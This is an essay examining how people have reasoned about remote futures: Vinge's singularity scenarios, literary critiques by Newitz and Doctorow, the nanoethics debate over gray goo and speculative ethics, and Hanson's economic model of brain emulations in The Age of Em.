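In February 2007 Vinge spoke to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on a scale of thousands of years. He believed that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical, so in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) assumed that it never comes. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

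His starting point was an "Age of Failed Dreams". Programmers never learn to make full use of faster hardware, and larger and larger software projects collapse. Customers stop paying for better chips, so manufacturers stop developing them, even though no physical limit stands in the way. In 2040 elderly nerds wander about their retirement homes asking where the singularity is. From there the future could branch in three ways:

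- *A Return to MADness:* Environmental stress drives countries back to a nuclear standoff, and one "bad afternoon" they fight the war. The name plays on MAD, or mutually assured destruction.
- *The Golden Age:* Population falls peacefully, and well-educated, well-connected people achieve a high standard of living everywhere.
- *The Wheel of Time:* Civilisation goes through repeated disasters and recoveries. Vinge thought this the most probable of the three.

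Vinge (2005) had explained the method two years earlier in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, where he told software engineers not to trust any trend extrapolation or any "single grand projection". He advised them to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each, while admitting that the set would not cover every surprise. The singularity was one of four scenarios in that talk, so although Vinge had put dates on it, he did not want anyone to plan around it alone.

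The 2007 scenarios led Vinge to two main recommendations. One was research into extending healthy life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care about what happens then. The other was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which he thought would probably also matter if a singularity happened. Launching a kilogram into low orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he wanted people to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut this by a factor of ten. Governments could help by promising to buy a set tonnage of launches every year from any company that met a set price. This works much like an if-then commitment, since governments pay only once the condition is met. Companies have since lowered launch prices severalfold with reusable rockets.

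It is sensible to look for measures that help in several futures, but the scenarios don't test those measures, because they come without probabilities or costs. Science fiction writers had already been recommending one of the measures, space colonies, for most of the twentieth century. Vinge was frank about the shortage of evidence. Doctors learn which diets are dangerous by following thousands of people, as the Framingham study of heart disease did, but humanity has only one history to study. Vinge hoped that separate settlements would one day provide more histories.

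### Newitz and the disruptions of the past

Annalee Newitz, a journalist and novelist, also turned to history, but to criticize the promise of the singularity. Newitz's 2010 essay on io9 begins with an enthusiast who claimed that eating potato chips after the singularity would bring sublime ecstasy. Newitz objects that this is only a more intense version of the present, whereas technologies that transform a society also change what people want and create new problems, such as the resistant bacteria that followed penicillin.

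Newitz's other main example is industrial Manchester. Pamphleteers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries promised that machines would bring an age of leisure. When Friedrich Engels walked through the city in the 1840s, he was shocked at how pollution and crowded factory districts had wrecked people's lives. Newitz thinks Engels's book about the city would have stunned reformers fifty years earlier, many of whom expected industry to free the poor from hard labour. Newitz grants that industrialisation made society more productive and improved many workers' lives.

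In a companion piece, io9's *What Is The Singularity And Will You Live To See It?*, Newitz defines the singularity broadly, as the moment when a civilisation changes so much that earlier generations could not understand it. The internet would count for someone from the year 1200, and the industrial revolution could count too. Under this definition, the singularity is a model of disruptions that have already happened rather than a paradise to look forward to.

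Both examples are less surprising than Newitz suggests. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that taking too little of it could make microbes resistant. In the 1790s, half a century before Engels, doctors in Manchester blamed the cotton mills for spreading fever. Some people foresaw these problems, but too few acted on the warnings. Newitz partly accepts this, writing that "it's not that we couldn't anticipate these problems". If so, the examples support planning at least as much as they support thought experiments.

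Vinge would also have rejected the comparison. In a message that Hanson posted as *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"* (1998), Vinge wrote that the human mind was flexible enough to cope with past changes in technology, but that the coming change would be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Humans developed penicillin and dealt with its consequences, so we can't infer from that example whether a superhuman mind would be caught out in the same way.

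The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further than Newitz in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. It had everything people expect of the future one, including unpredictable technical growth, the fusion of people with machines, and vast inhuman systems for processing information, which he identified as markets and bureaucracies. Makrehchi finds no strict singularity in the same history, and disagrees with Shalizi mainly over whether a change that people later learn to manage counts as one.

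Shortly after Vinge's death, the political scientist Henry Farrell drew a policy lesson from this history. In Programmable Mutter's *Vico's Singularity*, he observes that nobody fully understands markets, bureaucracies or democracies, yet people moderate them and set one against another to make room to live. This is a good reply to the idea that losing the old models means losing all control. But people had generations to learn to do this, and Vinge expected the singularity to allow far less time. Farrell is also betting that AI systems will not have wills of their own any time soon, whereas Vinge expected that they would.

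### Doctorow's three singularities

The novelist Cory Doctorow replied to Newitz on Boing Boing, exempting fiction from the criticism. He distinguished three singularities: a scientific prediction, a social project that people try to bring about, and a subject for literature. He named Vinge's *Rainbows End* among the novels that look for the problems hidden inside technical solutions.

Doctorow added the example of record companies, which correctly predicted that people would have disc players in every room and would buy all their music again on compact disc. They did not predict that computers would soon copy those discs and that listeners would share the music over the internet. They assumed that technology would advance far enough to benefit them and then stop. This example is more useful than penicillin because the mistake is specific. People who like what they forecast can guard against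 it by extending the same trend another ten years.

The distinction matters because a forecast has to justify steps that a novelist can skip without harming the story. In *When the Singularity Is More than a Literary Device* (2005), an interview with Ray Kurzweil published in Asimov's Science Fiction, Doctorow compared his own singularity stories to romance novels, which start from love but take a very different shape. He then questioned a step in Kurzweil's forecast, which was to evolve a computer model of a human brain by generating many versions and keeping the best. Doctorow asked how a machine could judge which of a trillion models was most like a conscious mind, since without such a test there is nothing to select for. Kurzweil admitted that his earlier book had used "a sleight of hand" here, and said that his new one dealt with the problem in depth.

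Doctorow has long argued that science fiction describes the time in which people write it. In *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007), he explains this with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's finding that people fill the gaps in their picture of the future with the present. He also treats the singularity there as a happy apocalypse, the end point of faith in progress. In *Radical Presentism in Tin House* (2009), he says the singularity expresses the anxiety of people who did well out of technology and now see their children handling it better. In *A Vocabulary for Speaking about the Future* (2012), he says it reflects a fear that technology is disrupting institutions so quickly that all stability is lost.

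These readings could all be right, but Doctorow gives no way of finding out. He comes closest in *Skynet Ascendant* (2015), where he points out that editors, booksellers and readers filter the futures that writers imagine, so the popular ones should reveal common hopes and fears. Someone could check this by comparing sales with opinion surveys over several decades, though people who buy science fiction are only part of a society.

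Doctorow has also made predictions. In January 2026, in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, he wrote that he does not predict the future, and that if anyone could, nobody would be able to change it. But the title is a prediction, and Kilian (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*, reports another from Doctorow's 2026 book. The argument against prediction is also mistaken, because a forecast that a river will flood if nobody raises the bank is useful when people can raise it.

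### What a story can establish

By November 2022 Newitz no longer wanted to use the singularity even as a model. In the newsletter The Hypothesis, Newitz described cyberpunk, the science fiction of hackers and sentient AI, as a "retro-future", a vision of tomorrow that feels like the past, and thought the singularity was becoming one too. This goes further than the thought-experiment position, which rejects the singularity as a forecast but still uses it to understand how technology disrupts society. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and powerful AI stopped looking like an old-fashioned subject. Newitz's other point, that AI will make a few people very rich at everyone else's expense, does not depend on whether the subject seems dated. But the "Jackpot" that Newitz put in the singularity's place is also fiction, from William Gibson's 2014 novel *The Peripheral*. To choose between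 the two stories, readers need real-world evidence about who owns AI systems and how quickly the systems improve.

A story is good at refuting a claim that something must be so, and it doesn't need an experiment to do it. Vinge questioned the common assumption that living forever would be wonderful by imagining an immortal mind. He concluded that if the mind never grew, it would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and if it did grow, it would eventually have little in common with the person it started as.

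Stories can also make small things visible. Doctorow compares a science fiction writer to a doctor who swabs a patient's throat and grows the sample in a dish until it is large enough to identify. The comparison is helpful, but identifying the bacterium doesn't tell the doctor how many people in the town carry it. A novelist, unlike the doctor, can also invent the patient. The head teacher who imagined 800 extra children learned something true about the school only because they knew how many meals the real kitchen could cook.

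The singularity poses a further difficulty for writers, who have to leave out the part that nobody can imagine. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* lists their usual ways around this. They tell the story through animals or people whom the change has passed by, stop before it happens, or skip over it, as Vinge did in *Marooned in Realtime*. Readers can learn from these books about being left behind or living through the approach, but not about how likely a singularity is, when it would come or what would prevent it, because the author has already decided those things.

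Stories do change how people argue and what they build. Doctorow's favourite example is *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which lets an opponent of surveillance evoke all the novel's horrors by calling a proposal "Orwellian". The word works just as well against a harmless proposal as against a dangerous one. The novelist Neal Stephenson told Doctorow that technology start-ups in the 1990s gave new employees his satirical novel *Snow Crash* and said it was the business plan. Charles Stross, who has written several singularity novels, complained that rich technologists had read cyberpunk and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

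## The dispute over speculative ethics in nanotechnology

Readers can mistake a thought experiment for a forecast. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. Two paragraphs and a note in the book describe a disaster he called "gray goo". Many people came to see it as the likely outcome of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. By 2007 philosophers were arguing about whether anyone should study the ethics of technologies that might never exist.

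### Gray goo and what came instead

Drexler's machines, called assemblers, would put molecules in place one at a time. Enthusiasts expected them to make goods almost free and to repair human cells from the inside. An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals didn't run out long before. This growth is exponential, not hyperbolic like von Foerster's.

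In the gray goo scenario, nothing contains Drexler's self-copying machines. They would consist mostly of diamond, so they would need carbon to make more. Ball explains in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that they could get it from sugar, wood or people.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned a wide audience in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Only large governments could get the materials and expertise for nuclear weapons, but he thought much smaller groups might use the new technologies. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Critics replied that he had left out how society usually reacts to a new technology while it is still developing.

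Others questioned the physics. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that an assembler's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, making them too fat for the work and too sticky to release what they picked up. Robert Freitas, a nanomedicine researcher, assumed that the machines would work and calculated how people might detect them. He found that replicators consuming the biosphere would give off heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to do so, and faster ones would be easier to detect.

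The official assessments were less alarming than Joy's essay. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concluded that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators. Both bodies were more worried about nanoparticles, which companies were already selling, and wanted the law to treat them as new chemicals. In 2006 the US National Academies found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately a factory of Drexler's kind would work.

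Drexler had changed his emphasis by then. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators, because fixed machines in a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. He said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo" and complained that the old fears were interfering with current research. So even a thought experiment can do harm if people forget that it is hypothetical.

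Nobody is known to have built a general-purpose assembler. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones describe nanoscale particles as the field's most fruitful product, with uses in circuits, textiles and cosmetics. Chip makers now work with features a few nanometres thick, and hundreds of millions of people have received Covid vaccines that carry their active ingredient in tiny fat particles. These technologies are important, but they have little in common with those Drexler and Joy described.

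### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised a way of arguing that he found throughout the ethics of nanotechnology, especially in debates about improving human bodies and minds. It works like this:

1. A writer asks readers to grant a remote possibility for the sake of argument, such as a cure for ageing.
2. The writer describes a consequence that seems to need attention now.
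3. Readers start to treat the possibility as something on its way, although nobody has given any evidence for it.
4. People work on the imagined problem and have less time for existing ones.

If doctors could one day stop ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some enthusiasts go on to suggest that anyone who questions research on ageing today is complicit in murder. Because that accusation is about the actual world rather than an imagined one, it needs evidence that the research could succeed within some relevant period.

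The fourth step depends on the premise that ethicists' concern is, in Nordmann's words, a "scarce and valuable resource". He wanted them to direct more of it to deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression but can also change a patient's mood. He also mentioned radio tags that track what is in a building, and new materials, since few twentieth-century inventions had mattered more than plastics.

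Nordmann contrasted all this with climate change. Someone who says that the Netherlands will flood if warming continues invites people to ask whether it will continue and how to stop it. According to Nordmann, the public checked that the trend was real before acting, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. In 2008, however, a Dutch government commission advised the country to prepare for a sea-level rise of up to 1.3 metres by 2100. The commission had good evidence for the "if" when it planned for the "then".

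Nordmann also objected to shifting the burden of proof, and one of his examples concerned AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that it is a big assumption that there will be no human-level AI by 2050, so it is important to consider that someone might build it within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating an uncertain event as if it were as likely as not. This is unfair, because Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility. But Nordmann was right that a lack of proof against something is not evidence for it. Twenty years later, supporters and critics of Bostrom's claim can argue about the performance of real systems.

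A further objection is that nobody can coherently imagine a better kind of human being. People can imagine playing the piano like Glenn Gould, but they cannot say whether humanity would be better off with more Gandhis. Nordmann thought enthusiasts avoid this difficulty by treating a person as a list of functions, such as memory or lifespan, to improve one at a time. This may be a good criticism of plans to redesign people, but a government can prepare for mass unemployment without knowing what a perfect human would be.

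Nordmann does not object to imagined futures as such. Descartes imagined a demon who deceives the senses, and philosophers take such cases seriously enough to learn from them, but do "not take them seriously enough to believe them". Asking people what body and mind they would choose can show what they think of the ones they have. Nordmann therefore comes close to accepting all three claims of the thought-experiment position. He doubts the forecasts, values the visions as a way for society to reflect on itself, and thinks that taking them literally diverts attention.

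### The trouble with extending a trend

A year later, Nordmann (2008) applied the criticism to the singularity in *Singular Simplicity*. He doubted that technical progress was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, thought he had seen far less change, apart from information technology and the contraceptive pill.

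This is a useful reminder that faster chips don't automatically mean faster improvements in people's lives. But the result depends on which inventions Nordmann lists, and he wrote only a year after the first iPhone went on sale. His argument also applies only to accelerating change, one of the three senses of "singularity". Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that can design better machines, a step Nordmann offers no argument against. It does not need progress to have sped up between 1880 and 2008.

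His criticism of careless extrapolation is more convincing. Moore's law lasted partly because chip makers adopted it as a target and spent huge sums to meet it, so it gives no reason to expect similar progress in medicine or brain science. His main example is a device that lets paralysed people spell words by concentrating. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and the draft minutes of a workshop suggested that they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020.

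The date does not follow from the figures. Speech carries roughly 2,000 bits a minute. If the rate had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have passed speech in about 2011. If it had instead kept gaining the same number of bits each year, it would have reached only about 170 bits a minute by 2020.

Later results counted partly against both sides. In 2023 two research teams in California reported that implants let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The implants detect attempts to move the mouth and tongue. They do not read thoughts, and Nordmann had said that reading thoughts was a different and much harder problem. But he had also called the procedure far more tedious than speech, and within fifteen years engineers made it much less so by measuring attempted movements instead.

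Nordmann suggested that such claims survive because research now crosses so many disciplines. Scientists are sceptical about extraordinary claims in their own field, but in a joint project they have to take their partners' claims on trust, and they all want the project funded. This is plausible, though he gives no evidence of how often it happens.

### Roache's reply: how much is at stake

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was beside the point. She thought ethicists should concentrate on the issues that matter most for achieving what is valuable, whether or not those issues are current or likely. If an outcome would be harmful enough, it can be worth preparing for even when it is very improbable. She also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

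For example, a 50 percent chance of harm to 1,000 people has an expected 500 victims, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm to 10 million has an expected 10,000. An ethicist who considered only likelihood would prioritize the first risk, even though its expected harm is smaller. In the formula p × r × L, Nordmann looks mainly at p, the probability, while Roache insists on considering L, the size of the loss.

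The weak point in applying this to gray goo is r, the share of the loss that the work would avert. An essay written in 2007 about controlling assemblers helps only if it is still relevant when someone builds them. Drexler's view of how they would work changed between 1986 and 2004, and much of the earlier worry about runaway replicators did not apply to his desktop factories. Waiting can be better when the details matter and a warning is likely to come in time.

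In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) answered the argument about stakes. The editors of a book on nanoethics had suggested that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this overlooks the opportunity cost, which is part of c in the formula. For instance, ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts while largely neglecting remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

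Roache's rule already accounts for opportunity cost, because doing the most good requires considering the alternatives. The two sides therefore agree on the principle more than they seem to. They disagree about how likely the remote technologies are and how much early thinking would help.

An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School proposes, as a compromise, that work on idealised technologies should yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. This is a sensible default, but Freitas's calculation shows that it is too strict. He knew nothing about the design of real replicators, but he knew enough about heat to suggest a practical way to detect them. Diane Michelfelder, in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

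### Grunwald's ways of reading a vision

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, accepted that speculation has a place but denied that it is applied ethics. Applied ethics tells people what to do about a problem they have. Grunwald called work on distant visions "explorative philosophy", whose first task should be to establish how much anyone knows about those visions.

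He later distinguished three ways in which studies of the future can guide people:

- *When studies agree:* If reliable knowledge leads to much the same forecast, decision-makers can look for the best response to it. Grunwald thought this rare in social questions.
- *When they differ within limits:* Scenarios of the world's energy demand in 2050 differed by factors of two to four, but experts could still rule out the extremes. Decision-makers can then look for robust actions.
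- *When they conflict completely:* Visions of nanotechnology ranged from paradise to the end of life, with no agreed way to rank them. They can't support a plan, but people can study them for what they reveal about the present.

The third way treats a vision as evidence about the people who hold it. In *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) say this approach studies current images of the future rather than the future itself. Nordmann quotes an advocate of immortality who complains that nature "imprisons" the wonderful brain inside a weak and short-lived body. Whether or not immortality is possible, the complaint shows that the advocate regards the body as faulty equipment. That attitude could affect how a society treats disabled or old people now.

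This is a fair use of visions that nobody can test, and Nordmann himself later worked on it with Grunwald. But like Doctorow's readings of science fiction, it offers no obvious way to settle disagreements, and it gives no protection if the vision comes true. Grunwald's categories do allow a subject to be reclassified, though. If experts come to agree on some limits to what is likely, decision-makers can move from interpreting the visions to looking for robust actions.

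### Did anyone neglect a real problem because of gray goo?

The claim that speculation misdirected attention is partly about how ethicists spent their time. Nordmann and Rip recall that researchers in Toronto complained in 2003 about a shortage of serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology. Six years later the field had its own journal, at least ten books, and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip call most of this work too futuristic, but they don't say how much of it dealt with remote technologies. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, found that many authors framed the issues as risks and benefits, a framing that could apply to toxic particles as well as assemblers.

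The rapid growth also makes attention look less scarce than Nordmann assumed. Some people probably joined the field because the visions were exciting. King and colleagues think gray goo probably took up attention that would have done far more good elsewhere. But they also report that some environmental groups apparently used the fear of it to win support for their concerns about existing companies. The Royal Society's inquiry, which took place amid publicity about gray goo, put nanoparticles on the regulators' agenda.

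Research budgets suggest that safety research competed for money more with other nanotechnology research than with speculative ethics. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative reported spending about $35 million on health and environmental safety in 2005, or 3 percent of a budget of around $1.2 billion. By 2010 this rose to about $90 million out of $1.9 billion, nearly 5 percent. Andrew Maynard, a specialist in nanotechnology risks, judged that only about $11 million of the 2005 research was highly relevant to safety. In Britain, government advisers complained in 2007 that the country had spent only about £3 million on the subject in five years.

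Safety research was short of money, but most of the rest of the nanotechnology funding went to development, and very little to philosophers. If ethicists had stopped writing about immortality, toxicologists would have had little more money for their research.

Regulators were slow too. Manufacturers were putting nanoparticles in sunscreens in the 1990s, but the European Union did not require labels on cosmetics containing nanomaterials until 2013, or add detailed rules on nanomaterials to its main chemicals law until 2020. Distraction could explain some of the delay, but a simpler explanation is that officials struggled to agree on what counts as a nanomaterial and how to test one. These budgets and dates show that a real problem was neglected, but not that attention to gray goo caused the neglect.

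Similar complaints have continued in other fields. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that unrealistic scenarios have taken attention from problems that matter for patient care. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, points out that bioethicists began with long-established medical practices, whereas nanoethicists had much less to work on.

The Human Genome Project started early on ethics, setting aside 5 percent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its leader, Francis Collins, imagined that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genes, which was far too optimistic. King and colleagues nevertheless think the early work helped produce useful guidelines and laws. In 2008, for example, the United States banned health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic tests. The law was useful even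 though the forecast was wrong, because the tests already existed and people were afraid to take them.

### Once the technology is close

Some of Nordmann's argument applies no matter how close a technology is. Assuming that something will happen doesn't by itself prove the consequences claimed to follow, and a trend in one field is weak evidence about another. People who call for action against a danger should also give evidence that it is real, especially when they stand to gain from being believed.

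Nordmann's advice to look away from enhancement technologies depends much more on their being remote. He called them "incredible" and wanted ethicists to deal with existing technologies first. Once a remote technology exists, ethicists' limited attention becomes a reason to study it. In 2007 he listed the privacy of brain data among the questions that people were raising too soon. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024. Neither waited for a machine that could read thoughts, because devices that record brain signals were already on sale.

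Nordmann did not say how to tell when a technology has stopped being remote. If ethicists wait until it is on sale, they may be too late for work that takes ten years. He did suggest, as a partial test, that an extrapolation deserves attention if it underlies research that someone is already funding. Gray goo would have failed this test in 2007, since the main government programmes were paying for particles, materials and electronics. AI systems that do AI research pass it now, because companies are funding and using them. Under Nordmann's approach, ethicists would examine what those systems can do and what the companies promise before discussing life among superintelligent machines.

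## The Age of Em: one scenario worked out with standard economics

Nordmann objected to writers who assume a remote technology and then reason about its consequences. Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the debate on Vinge's essay, did this for an entire book in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that engineers could scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. He called such a copy an em, short for emulation. An em has the memories, skills and habits of the original person, but it can run faster or slower than a human brain, and copying it is as easy as copying a file.

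Hanson also assumed that brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can redesign an em beyond small tweaks, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. Otherwise he applied standard physics, economics and psychology to a world with competitive markets and little regulation. He chose the outcome that looked most likely, and when several looked about equally likely he tended to choose the simplest. The result is a single scenario that covers topics ranging from love to how well buildings resist earthquakes.

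Sandberg, in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, thought Hanson defended the idea of ems so little that the book looked a bit too much like the if-then reasoning Nordmann disliked. Hanson, as Sandberg quotes him, put the chance of this exact scenario far below one in a thousand, but expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of futures that meet his key assumptions and in at least 10 percent of all futures. These odds are hard to score because Hanson didn't say how to check whether the analysis had been useful. Unlike later AI scenarios, the book has no timetable, though Hanson suggests that cheap ems might arrive within about a century.

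### From cheap copies to low wages

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first machine with human abilities might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Suppose an em accountant costs $10,000 a year to run, including energy and cooling, and a human accountant earns $60,000.

1. An employer who replaces a human accountant with a copy saves up to $50,000 a year, so employers make copies.
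2. With more accountants competing for work, pay falls to $40,000 and then to $20,000. Another copy is still worth making, because it earns more than it costs to run.
3. At $10,000 a new copy only just covers its costs, and the copying stops.
4. Human accountants now have to compete with workers who charge $10,000. If the cost of computing halves every two years, they face a wage of $5,000 two years later and $2,500 two years after that. An em can live on this, but a person who needs food and a home can't.

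Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em, or $40,000 in this example. He thought this would take only about 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

Economic growth doesn't keep wages up, because employers can meet new demand by copying workers. If demand for accountants doubles, they make twice as many copies. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human populations similarly grow until wages are barely enough to live on. Industrial countries escaped this because output grew faster than the number of workers, but factories could produce ems as quickly as they produce other machines.

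People who own capital do very well. A $10,000 investment that doubled every month would be worth about $41 million after a year. Hanson expected the human share of all wealth to shrink, so human investments would grow more slowly than the economy, but even doubling every two months would turn $10,000 into $640,000 in a year. Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, dislikes most of the book but agrees that capital owners would do well. He wrote in a post on Econlib that humans would go on consuming far more than they need to survive, while the machines earned only their subsistence.

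That is an average, though, and the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 percent of its wealth. Hanson wrote that people with no stake in the em economy were "likely to starve". Newitz's "Jackpot" raised the same worry about who owns the technology, which Hanson derived from costs. He advised people to hold assets as well as earn a wage. This is a robust action for people with savings, since it also helps if they fall ill or their industry declines, but it doesn't help people with nothing to invest.

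### The growth model behind the argument

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put a similar argument into a standard growth model that covers any machine able to do human jobs:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Labour is the sum of human and machine workers.

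While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers are worth building, investors keep building them until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer. The wage is then tied to the price of a computer and falls with it.

Growth speeds up at the same time. Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7 percent a year. Steady growth is then:

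- *Before machine workers:* (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02), or about 4.3 percent a year.
- *After:* (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 45 percent a year.

In this model, falling computer prices used to affect only 2 percent of the economy, but now they also make labour cheaper. Because the economy can produce more of its own inputs and reinvest in them, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

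The fall in wages is the best-known result, but it is less certain than the faster growth. Hanson also tried a version in which customers have a modest preference for human waiters, nurses or musicians, so human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05. Output then still doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it.

Hanson called his estimates conservative because he assumed growth would not speed up technical progress. But he also assumed that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, which makes the estimated growth faster. The paper cites his extrapolation of past growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years. That shift has not happened. Missing a median date is a reason to distrust dates from the same kind of extrapolation, though it does not refute the model.

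### Growth, cities, work and status

In the book, Hanson chose a doubling time of one month. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) quotes the two arguments for it. One is that a 3D printer can already print about half its own parts in three days. If other machines could make the rest as fast, the printer could copy itself in a week. If the other parts took ten times as long, copying would take five weeks.

The other argument comes from history. According to Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering and every 900 years when they farmed, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. A third jump of this size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson gives a week to a month, but only the slower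 end of that range fits his own figures.

An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson thought the em era would last only a year or two before another transition. A typical em would run roughly 1,000 times as fast as a human mind, so it would experience the era as one or two thousand years.

These speeds shape the ems' cities. An em that reacts 1,000 times faster than a person needs a reply within about a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two such ems can chat comfortably only if they are at most about 15 kilometres apart. Ems meet in virtual reality, which removes the traffic that limits human cities. Most live in a few enormous, hot, dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half of the space.

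Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. Employers copy the best trained workers, so most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Copies called "spurs" do most of the work, starting in the morning and retiring or ending after the day's work. Most ems are near their most productive age, which Hanson put at 50 or more years of experienced time.

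Pay is fairly equal, so status depends more on speed. Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, and faster ems have many marks of high status. Hanson expected speeds to cluster about a factor of eight apart, creating something like social classes. One class might run at 1,000 times human speed and the next at 8,000.

### If the workers are AI systems instead

Capable AI arrived before brain emulation. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and nobody has emulated one. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em* for Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey singled out Hanson's assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand as one of the most uncertain. Intelligence may well be hard to understand, but engineers have trained capable AI systems without understanding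 it.

Some of Hanson's conclusions need only workers that are cheap to copy, while others need those workers to be human.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | With AI in place of ems |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall towards the cost of running a machine | Cheap copying, competition, few human-only jobs | Holds once AI can do nearly every job |
| Owners of capital gain | Secure property rights | Holds, and AI needs no pay of its own |
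| Growth speeds up | Factories that can make workers | Probably holds, but the rate is uncertain |
| Huge, dense cities | Fast minds that need to talk to each other | Holds in part, since computers also benefit from short connections |
| 12-hour days, retirement, peak age | Human tiredness and ageing | Fails |
| Clans, romance, religion, status from speed | Human personalities | Fails |

Sandberg also thinks that the economic argument works for both ems and AI, because in both cases capital can turn almost directly into labour. But wages may change differently along the way. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compares jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. When the water covers a task, people who did it lose work, but the tasks still above water become more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised that of machinists and car designers. Ems would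 cover a wide range of tasks at once, because they can do almost anything that people can. AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so many workers may see their pay rise before it falls.

Caplan thinks that Hanson exaggerates the difference between ems and AI. He argues that employers would copy the humblest and most obedient workaholics, so ems would behave much like robots. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander expected employers to drug and alter ems until they were barely human. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that breaks make workers more productive, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that friendships help people at work. He added that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, is the kind of person employers would copy. Hanson's reply is reasonable for the early em era, but it gets weaker as engineers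 learn which parts of a mind they can remove.

### How errors build up along the chain

Suppose each step of an argument has a 90 percent chance of being right if the earlier steps are. A conclusion that takes four steps then has a 66 percent chance of being right. The chance falls to 12 percent with 20 steps and to about half of 1 percent with 50. Sandberg points out that extra details make a scenario more convincing to readers but less likely to be true.

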